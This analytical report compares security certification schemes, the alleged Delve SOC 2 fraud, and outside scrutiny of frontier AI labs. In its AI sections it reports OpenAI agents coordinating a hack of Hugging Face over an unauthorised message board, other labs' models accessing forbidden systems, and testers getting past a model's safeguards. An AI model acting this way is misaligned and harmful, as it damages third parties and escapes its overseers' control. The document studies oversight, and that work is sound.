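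Customers do prompt firms to seek outside assessment. The *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* (2024) by CBIZ, an American accounting and consulting group, found that a request from a customer or vendor was the most common reason for getting the type of auditor's report it studied. In the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), 35% of British organisations that had held the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate said they first got it mainly because government contracts required it.

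Demand for certificates also spreads from firm to firm. To get certified, a firm usually has to show that it checks its own suppliers, and the easiest way is to ask them for certificates too. *Delve into compliance theatre*, an episode of Patrick McKenzie's podcast Complex Systems, calls such schemes "intentionally viral". In the British survey, 15% of the scheme's users already required their suppliers to hold the certificate, and another 33% were considering it.

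### Five schemes

American business customers most often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report. A licensed accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, which are safeguards such as cutting off an employee's access on the day they leave. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that the result is technically an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months.

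The supplier decides much of what the accountant examines. It can choose among five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and it writes its own list of controls. In the 73 SOC 2 reports that CBIZ reviewed, the number of controls ranged from 34 to 382. Confidentiality adds two criteria and appeared in 64% of the reports, while privacy adds 18 and appeared in only 7%. Some suppliers do not need the privacy category because they hold little personal information, but CBIZ thinks the extra work deters others.

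ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and customers outside the United States ask for it more often. The firm decides which part of its business to cover, assesses the risks and chooses controls to deal with them. An outside certifier then checks that the system exists and that staff follow it. Common Criteria applies to products such as operating systems and the chips in bank cards. The maker states in writing what the product protects against, a licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a government body issues the certificate.

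FedRAMP is the American government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. The government sets the controls, and an accredited assessor tests them. The middle of the programme's three traditional levels has more than 300 controls. Cyber Essentials covers only five basic protections, including firewalls, prompt software updates and defences against malware. At the basic level, the firm fills in a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. At the Plus level, the assessor also tests a sample of the firm's computers.

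The costs in the table are rough and depend heavily on the size of the firm.

| Scheme | Who usually asks | Who sets the scope | Cost and time | What happens to a weak applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Business customers, mainly American | The firm | Roughly $10,000 to $100,000; several months | The report lists the faults and may carry a qualified opinion |
| ISO 27001 | Business customers worldwide | The firm | Similar; yearly checks and renewal every three years | It corrects the faults before getting a certificate |
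| Common Criteria | Governments and buyers of secure chips | The maker, often from an approved template | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars; a year or more at higher levels | It changes the product or withdraws |
| FedRAMP | US federal agencies | Mainly the government | Often over $1 million; a year or more by the traditional route | It fixes the faults, or gets no approval |
| Cyber Essentials | The UK government and its contractors | Mainly the scheme | A few hundred pounds for the basic level; more for Plus | It corrects its answers or systems and tries again |

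Few of these schemes publish their failures. SOC 2 reveals the most to a customer who reads the whole report, because the auditor lists each control that didn't work. CBIZ reviewed 193 reports, 120 of them on controls over financial reporting rather than SOC 2, and found at least one such exception in 55%. Only 11% had a qualified opinion, meaning that the auditor found a problem serious enough to limit the overall conclusion. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Can you fail a SOC 2 examination?* gives the example of a company whose developers could change live software without the right people noticing in time. But CBIZ also saw a few reports with 8 to 10 exceptions, mostly in related areas, and no qualification, and auditors don't have to explain why they didn't qualify their opinion.

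### Which is the strictest?

FedRAMP is the strictest of the five overall. A provider can't leave out the difficult controls, officials review the assessor's work, and the provider has to keep reporting after approval. But the provider usually chooses and pays its assessor, so the usual conflict of interest remains. In 2025 the government began testing a faster route that relies more on automated evidence, which could be stricter or laxer depending on what the automation checks.

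Common Criteria comes second. At its highest levels, examiners study a product more closely than FedRAMP's assessors do, but a maker can aim for a low level or make modest claims. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a fairly high level in 2002, but the template it was evaluated against assumed well-managed users and only casual or accidental attacks. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer worried about determined hackers could easily have misread it.

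A Type II SOC 2 report from a careful auditor probably ranks third, since the auditor tests whether controls worked over several months. Cyber Essentials Plus covers fewer controls, but an assessor tests them directly and the firm can't replace them with easier ones. I would put ISO 27001 about level with it, and the basic Cyber Essentials certificate last.

ISO 27001 may owe its high reputation more to its breadth than to its strictness. DSIT's researchers surveyed 53 organisations that held it but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five basic protections that Cyber Essentials requires. The sample is small, and some of these firms may have had good reasons to use other safeguards. Still, a customer who assumes that a firm with ISO 27001 also meets the Cyber Essentials requirements would often be wrong.

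### Do certified firms suffer fewer attacks?

Research on ISO 27001 has mostly measured financial performance rather than security. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016), in *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, found no significant financial benefit. Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2022), in *Information security and value creation*, found that certified American listed companies became more profitable and productive. Even if the positive result holds up, it would tell us little about security, because a certificate could raise profits by helping a company win large customers without preventing any attacks.

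Insurance claims are more direct evidence of security. DSIT cites 2022 data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than others with the same policy. Two years later the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, put the figure at 92% in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and said the government could now prove that the scheme improved security.

The figures are impressive, but they don't prove that certification reduces claims. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 6%. If all the certified firms are careful and four fifths of the others are careless, the uncertified firms will make claims in 5% of years, so certified firms will make 80% fewer claims. Only a very strong sorting of careful firms from careless ones could produce a gap this large by itself, so I suspect that the scheme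 has some real effect, but we can't tell how much from the claims data.

DSIT's survey of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified suggests that the two groups differ. The holders rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. They also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five protections without certification. DSIT warns that they may be overconfident, and some holders told interviewers that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. Certification could also have caused some of the greater worry, since firms learn about the dangers while getting certified.

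The protections seem to work. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested, while none were dealt with without them. That supports adopting the protections, but a firm can do so without a certificate, or get the basic certificate by giving wrong answers on the questionnaire.

A better test would look at firms that were required to certify, since that group isn't limited to firms already keen on security. The British wealth manager St. James's Place required the more than 2,000 small advisory firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported that security incidents fell by about 80%. But there was no comparison group, and the company was reporting on its own policy. As the customer, St. James's Place had also chosen the stricter level of certification and had a reason to care about the result,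 because a breach at an adviser would have harmed its own clients. Customers who only need to show that they asked for a certificate may gain much less security.

Few British firms have volunteered for certification. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, about 31,000 held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million that were eligible. That is under 1%, but most British businesses have no employees, and the share is about 2% of the roughly 1.4 million that do. The certificate is cheap and easy to get, so cost can't be the main reason more firms don't have one. Most evidently have no customer who insists on it.

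### Laws that reward good security

Several American states also offer firms a legal reason to improve their security. Ohio's 2018 law gives a business an affirmative defence against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must have and follow a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include the ISO 27000 family and FedRAMP, but not SOC 2. The defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract, which matter a great deal between business customers and suppliers.

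Utah passed a similar law in 2021 and Iowa in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law blocks only punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Texas took the same approach in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. To qualify, a firm with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures such as password rules and staff training, while one with 100 or more must follow a full framework. Texas courts award punitive damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, so careful firms were unlikely to face them even without the law.

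None of these laws requires outside certification. A firm can run its own programme and prove in court that it was good enough. Suppose a firm would expect to lose $100,000 a year in lawsuits without the defence, and a certificate would raise its chance of proving the defence from 60% to 70%. The certificate is worth $10,000 a year in court. If it costs $30,000 a year, the law gives the firm a reason to improve its security but not to get certified.

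Nobody seems to have shown that the laws changed what firms do. A good study would compare security programmes or breaches in Ohio and similar states before and after 2018, but large companies run one programme for the whole country and can face lawsuits in many states, so any effect would be hard to detect. Tennessee's 2024 law, by contrast, protects companies from class actions over cyberattacks whether or not they follow any framework, unless they acted wilfully or with gross negligence, so companies there have no reason to get certified to gain that protection.

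### Certified firms that were hacked anyway

Even strict schemes have missed serious problems. The credit agency Equifax held an ISO 27001 certificate in 2017, when attackers stole data on about 147 million people. The company had failed to install a well-publicised software update. The same year, researchers discovered that Infineon chips had been generating weak encryption keys for years. The chips had passed Common Criteria evaluation at one of the higher levels, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards relied on them.

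In 2023 hackers linked to China read senior American officials' emails on Microsoft's Exchange Online, a service with FedRAMP approval. A government review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. FedRAMP's assessors had checked hundreds of controls, but this did not prevent the intrusion, which suggests that checking a long list of controls may not reveal how a company behaves.

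These cases show that a certificate is weak evidence that a firm can withstand a determined attacker, who needs to find only one fault. They don't show that certification is useless. Large companies are attractive targets and nearly all of them hold certificates, so most large breaches will happen at certified firms even if certification helps.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up that two former MIT students founded in 2023, sold software that promised to get companies through SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar examinations in days. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who said they worked for one of its clients, accused it in *Delve* (2026) of faking much of the process. DeepDelver alleged that the company supplied ready-made evidence,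 including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. Audit firms then allegedly signed the reports with little or no checking.

DeepDelver analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts, and found an identical sentence about security software in 493 of them. This is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it looks, because the sentence comes from the part in which a client describes its own systems, and clients often start from a template. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the overlap to clients using the same sets of controls.

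The auditors' conclusions are harder to explain. According to all 259 Type II reports, the client had made no significant changes to people or their roles during the period, so the auditor couldn't test how the client announced such changes. If each client had a 5% chance of making such a change, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about two in a million. All 259 reports were also missing the same word in a sentence about security incidents. According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its systems, and the signed versions that DeepDelver checked differed from the drafts only in the signature.

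Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final opinions, and that what DeepDelver calls fake evidence was standard templates. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, calls the posts a smear campaign that mixes fabricated claims with selected screenshots. He says an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences and stole internal data. He also apologises for falling short of the company's own standards and offers customers free repeat audits.

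The reply doesn't refute the main evidence. Kaushik says that the attacker took Delve's audit tracking spreadsheet, which implies that the spreadsheet is real, however DeepDelver got it. He also says Delve has stopped "any automation that interacts with audit workflows" and removed audit firms that didn't meet its standards. I find it hard to believe that auditors independently examined all of these companies and reached the same conclusions in the same words. Still, none of this evidence proves that anyone intended fraud, and an anonymous accuser with stolen documents deserves some suspicion.

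DeepDelver's account of being a Delve customer is just as useful to the sceptics. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve offered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test of the client's defences for $6,000. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been $30 an hour. The client had no time to rewrite security policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway. It also closed deals with the help of a web page that listed protections it didn't have. By this account, the client wanted to satisfy its own customers quickly and Delve sold it a way to do that, so the client wasn't simply a victim.

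### Who checks the auditors?

Accountants had complained about this part of the market before the Delve story broke. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy that February, quotes Sean Linton, chair of a SOC 2 working group at the American accountants' institute (AICPA), describing intense pressure on fees. Software vendors promise a report within weeks or even hours and send clients to accounting firms that will deliver one. Linton and the other auditors quoted compete with those firms, so they have an interest in saying this, but their account is what the sceptics would expect. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if a vendor's contract limits the auditor's control over scope, timing or evidence.

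American accounting firms that perform SOC 2 audits must have another firm review their work, ordinarily about every three and a half years. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) looked up the review records of 261 SOC 2 auditors. 193 had a public, up-to-date pass without deficiencies, 31 kept their result hidden, 9 had never completed a review and 4 had failed. Rubbinaccio works for a competitor of Delve, but anyone can check most of these records. A new firm's first review usually isn't due for 18 months, and Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that an unserious firm could sell many reports in that time.

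A peer review may not catch copied text anyway. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, a statement from one of Delve's customers, noted that its auditor, Accorp, had been through peer review. Accorp is one of the two firms that DeepDelver says handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients. A reviewer who opens a single file might see a normal report, since copied text shows up only when you compare reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new advice that reviewers may compare about five of a firm's reports if its timelines look unreasonably short or there are other warning signs.

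Large customers could have made the same comparison, because they collect reports from hundreds of suppliers. Yet some large technology companies appear to have accepted paperwork that came through Delve, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A purchasing department that has to record whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report can do so without reading the report. As long as customers buy this way, a supplier that pays for a thorough audit is treated the same as one that paid $6,000.

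## What frontier AI developers have accepted and refused

AI labs hold the same kinds of security certificate as other business software suppliers. By December 2026 some labs had also let outsiders test unreleased models, interview staff and publish criticism, which is far more than a purchasing department asks for. But no developer is known to have volunteered for an examination that could keep a model off the market.

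When labs say they accept oversight, they often mean that they have promised to accept it later. A promise places little burden on a lab until an audit begins, so it is weaker evidence of willingness than giving confidential records to someone who may publish unfavorable findings.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the lab says about a particular system, while an AAL-2 audit covers the whole company and relies less on its word. In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice.

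The levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the lab is, so an AAL-2 audit could find with fairly high confidence that a lab is careless. A pledge has no level because signing one doesn't involve an audit.

The grades below are rough because the scale suits audits of whole companies, and most of what labs have accepted is narrower. Three METR employees are among the paper's many authors, a possible conflict of interest when the scale is applied to METR's own work.

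### Ordinary certificates

Anthropic and OpenAI offer business customers SOC 2 reports and hold ISO 27001 certificates. Some developers have also been certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and review its own performance. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, the firm Desai runs, had certified it. Google's cloud business also holds an ISO 42001 certificate.

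Like the environmental standard ISO 14001, ISO 42001 covers procedures, not results. A certifier could refuse a lab that had no procedure for assessing risks, but not one whose model was too capable of helping people make weapons, because the standard sets no limit on that capability.

OpenAI already had its security certificates when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. This doesn't mean the certifiers made a mistake, because they had examined how OpenAI protected customers' data, not whether its agents would attack somebody else. The certificates therefore don't belong on the assurance scale, although they are the only items in the labs' record that a certifier formally grants or refuses.

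### Government testers in Britain and America

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such testing. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the American institute now called CAISI access to their major new models before and after release.

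The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an early joint exercise. The American institute got around the model's built-in safeguards in most of its attempts, using publicly known techniques. Anthropic had already released the model when the institutes published the results. The test had no pass mark, so it is hard to say whether the model failed.

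Such testing can still make a model safer. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems it was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A lab has good reason to welcome a tester who finds this kind of flaw in private, because the flaw would hurt its customers and is quick to fix. Its interests are less clear when fixing a flaw would delay a model by six months.

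Google's record is mixed. It gave the British institute early access to Gemini 3 in late 2025. Earlier that year, 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking a safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing full details of its safety tests.

An American executive order in June 2026 set up an AI working group but kept the testing framework voluntary. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the order a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough." That same month, the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which suggests that it didn't always consider voluntary frameworks enough either.

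Most of this testing reaches about AAL-1. The institutes have expertise that private assessors lack, especially on weapons, but they mainly examine particular models and depend on the developer to provide them.

### Who signed the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sell in the EU have had legal duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Following the code is one way to show that they are meeting those duties, and developers that decline have to show it some other way. The European Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

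Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

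The safety chapter requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the most serious risks. There are two exceptions: the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory searched for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a lot, because there are so few evaluators and the developer runs the search.

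Whether a lab signed is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether it wants strict scrutiny. Meta still has to follow the law despite refusing, and the other companies only accepted a way to comply with rules that applied to them anyway. xAI's choice is more informative because the company apparently considered the copyright chapter a bigger burden than the safety chapter, although Musk had also supported a stricter safety bill in California.

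### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done the most searching outside work on record at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came first and examined the company's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to take autonomous actions that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have held up against a developer trying to game the review. For a later sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted text and judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

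METR's next published verdict was much less favourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

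This is about as close as a frontier lab has come to publicly failing an outside review. METR published its assessment of the original report alongside one of the planned corrections, so Anthropic couldn't quietly replace the weak version. But Opus 4.6 was already on the market, and the finding led to a better report but no restriction on the model.

In autumn 2026 METR went much further, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

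METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of both figures. Its main calculation gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, while other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

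That is a respectable reason, and it could be a safety reason if faster rivals would be more dangerous. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check whether METR chose the right one, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 suggests that the choice matters. Readers have still drawn large conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

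METR secured some protection against misleading omissions. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A careless company could still use such redaction rights to hide bad evidence, but the evaluator could disclose that material had been redacted.

A companion review shows why access to private documents matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.

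The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could not have made this criticism from the August report alone. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

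The autumn assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR had access to staff and internal data, which fits AAL-2, but it studied one question instead of the whole company.

### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

OpenAI accepted an outside inquiry after an accident that was already public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the investigation.

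OpenAI had published its own technical report, so readers could compare it with the outside report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's version mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. The outside report alarmed him much more. Mowshowitz is a strong critic of the labs' approach to safety, but the comparison is still useful because outsiders with only OpenAI's account would have known less about what the agents did.

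The investigators warned that using the roughly $400,000 in credits OpenAI supplied could weaken their investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). The free credits are a financial tie, but relying on the company's own models for help may be the bigger problem. If a model tended to overlook misconduct by similar models, the investigators might miss it too, even if no one at OpenAI interfered.

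The inquiry examined a narrow subject in depth. It corresponds roughly to AAL-1, since three people looking briefly at one incident couldn't judge the company as a whole.

### Who controlled the examinations?

METR's engagements with the two companies put different things under the company's control.

| Engagement | Access | Money and resources | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models | METR published; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
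| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned | About $400,000 in OpenAI credits | METR published on its own site |
| METR team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |

OpenAI has sometimes kept more control over publication than the table suggests. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model's training, which is typical of AAL-1.

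The team in the last row came out of a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026 he called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to do so whatever the others did. Anthropic then embedded six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

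Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's free model access and borrowed office space are in tension with the condition on dependence. Accenture has a larger conflict of interest, because it has partnered commercially with Anthropic since 2025 to sell AI services to businesses.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably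 have to step aside.

Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors over a finding it dislikes. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to assess. METR has twice published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, so its ties evidently don't stop it from criticising the company. Those ties could still affect which questions METR asks or how it reads ambiguous evidence, and the redactions make that difficult to check.

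### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

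The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
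3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Only the third layer involves an outsider, an auditor who checks whether a lab's controls worked as intended. The auditor could truthfully report that they did even if they were designed to do very little, because the accord sets no minimum standard for controls. As Desai noted, it also doesn't define who is qualified to judge them. It has no provision for delaying a release after a bad report.

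Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce any of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised the companies' "self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving the public. The FTC acted against TRUSTe for skipping reviews it had promised, so it would be a natural choice to act against a lab that promised audits and didn't get them.

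Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, both signatories, called the accord a start, and its text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more like a finished job. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, which is another reason to see the accord as a substitute for a law.

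In December several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made further pledges by signing ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Like the accord, the principles state what companies intend to do and don't require anyone to undergo an examination.

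### Support for standards bodies and audit laws

Some labs have also called for stronger institutions. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI, two months before the reported talks on an industry testing body. Such a body could be strict if it had the power to refuse a model, or could end up like the early Responsible Care programme, in which members graded their own progress. We can't tell from the talks alone which kind the companies want.

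AI developers disagreed over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though their objections went beyond the audits. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

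Anthropic endorsed a lighter Californian bill, SB 53, in September 2025, but legislators had already removed the outside audits included in an earlier draft, so we can't count that endorsement as support for compulsory audits. Amodei's call a year later for evaluators inside every frontier lab comes much closer to supporting them.

A lab gives up less by supporting a law that requires audits than by volunteering for an audit alone. Suppose a strict audit would delay each model by a month. A lab that volunteers falls a month behind its rivals, whereas a law would delay them all equally. A lab can therefore reasonably decline to go first while sincerely supporting compulsory audits. A lab also gives up almost nothing by supporting a bill it expects to fail, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from sincere support until the bill is close to passing.

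### Which of the four views predicted this?

The labs' record looks much less impressive once promises are separated from examinations.

| Scrutiny | Who accepted it | Consequence of a bad result | Rough level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 | Several labs, for business products | A critical report or no certificate | Outside the scale |
| Government testing | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others | Advice to the developer, sometimes published | AAL-1 |
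| EU code | Most large Western labs; xAI in part; not Meta | Possible fines under the law behind it | None from signing alone |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | Anthropic | Public criticism | AAL-1 |
| METR's autumn 2026 assessment | Anthropic | Public criticism, with evidence redacted | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | Public criticism | About AAL-1, on one incident |
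| White House accord | Six companies | None announced | None |

Outside pressure best explains when labs accepted scrutiny. Customers ask for the security certificates, and European law backs the code. The accord followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had accessed systems they shouldn't have, and several members of Congress wanted regulation. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began. Six rivals signed the same pledge that afternoon, so standing out from one another was probably not their main motive.

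The sceptics have a stronger case on the terms labs accepted, which are roughly what sceptics would expect from firms free to write their own conditions. Labs mostly chose their private assessors, could end the access they had granted, and in Anthropic's case could redact the evidence. The accord's signatories agreed to outside audits in general, without specifying who would do them or what would count as failure.

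Anthropic is the hardest case for both views. It invited METR's first review in 2025, well before the incidents of the following summer, and has kept working with METR after bad findings. The signalling view fits this better, especially since Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A careless lab could copy the arrangement, but it would risk an evaluator publicly reporting that it had hidden the important evidence. The signal is weaker because a lab can limit what an evaluator sees or stop inviting one. There is also little evidence so far that customers have rewarded Anthropic for these reviews.

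The liability view explains very little of the record, though nobody has really tested it. Apart from the EU's offer of more legal certainty, none of these arrangements gave a lab protection in court. Anthropic has reason to want such protection, since it warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI let outsiders publish a detailed account of a hack that is now the subject of a class action. This suggests that fear of creating evidence doesn't always stop a lab from accepting an inquiry, but the hack was already public, and the plaintiffs could have demanded many of the same records. A lab would risk much more by inviting an examiner to look for problems that nobody outside yet knew about.

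## Conditions that would make strict certification worth it to an AI lab

An AI lab will only invite examiners to look for problems that outsiders don't know about if it expects to gain more than it loses. Device makers, farmers and software suppliers make the same calculation, but with very different numbers.

### How labs differ from other firms

Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's June plan for federal regulation. The FDA collects registration fees from about 30,000 device establishments. With so few labs, nobody could repeat an experiment like the one in Gujarat, which compared hundreds of plants, and a pass rate would mean very little. But a government could examine every lab itself, which Khan thinks might be faster and more independent than building private assessors from scratch.

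An organic inspector can check a farm against a federal list of permitted substances, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Khan points out that the field has no agreed way to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, let alone the risk that people lose control of it.

Models also change quickly. One public tracker lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The FDA aims to decide on premarket approval within 285 days. If certification took that long, a lab might already have replaced the model by the time it got a decision.

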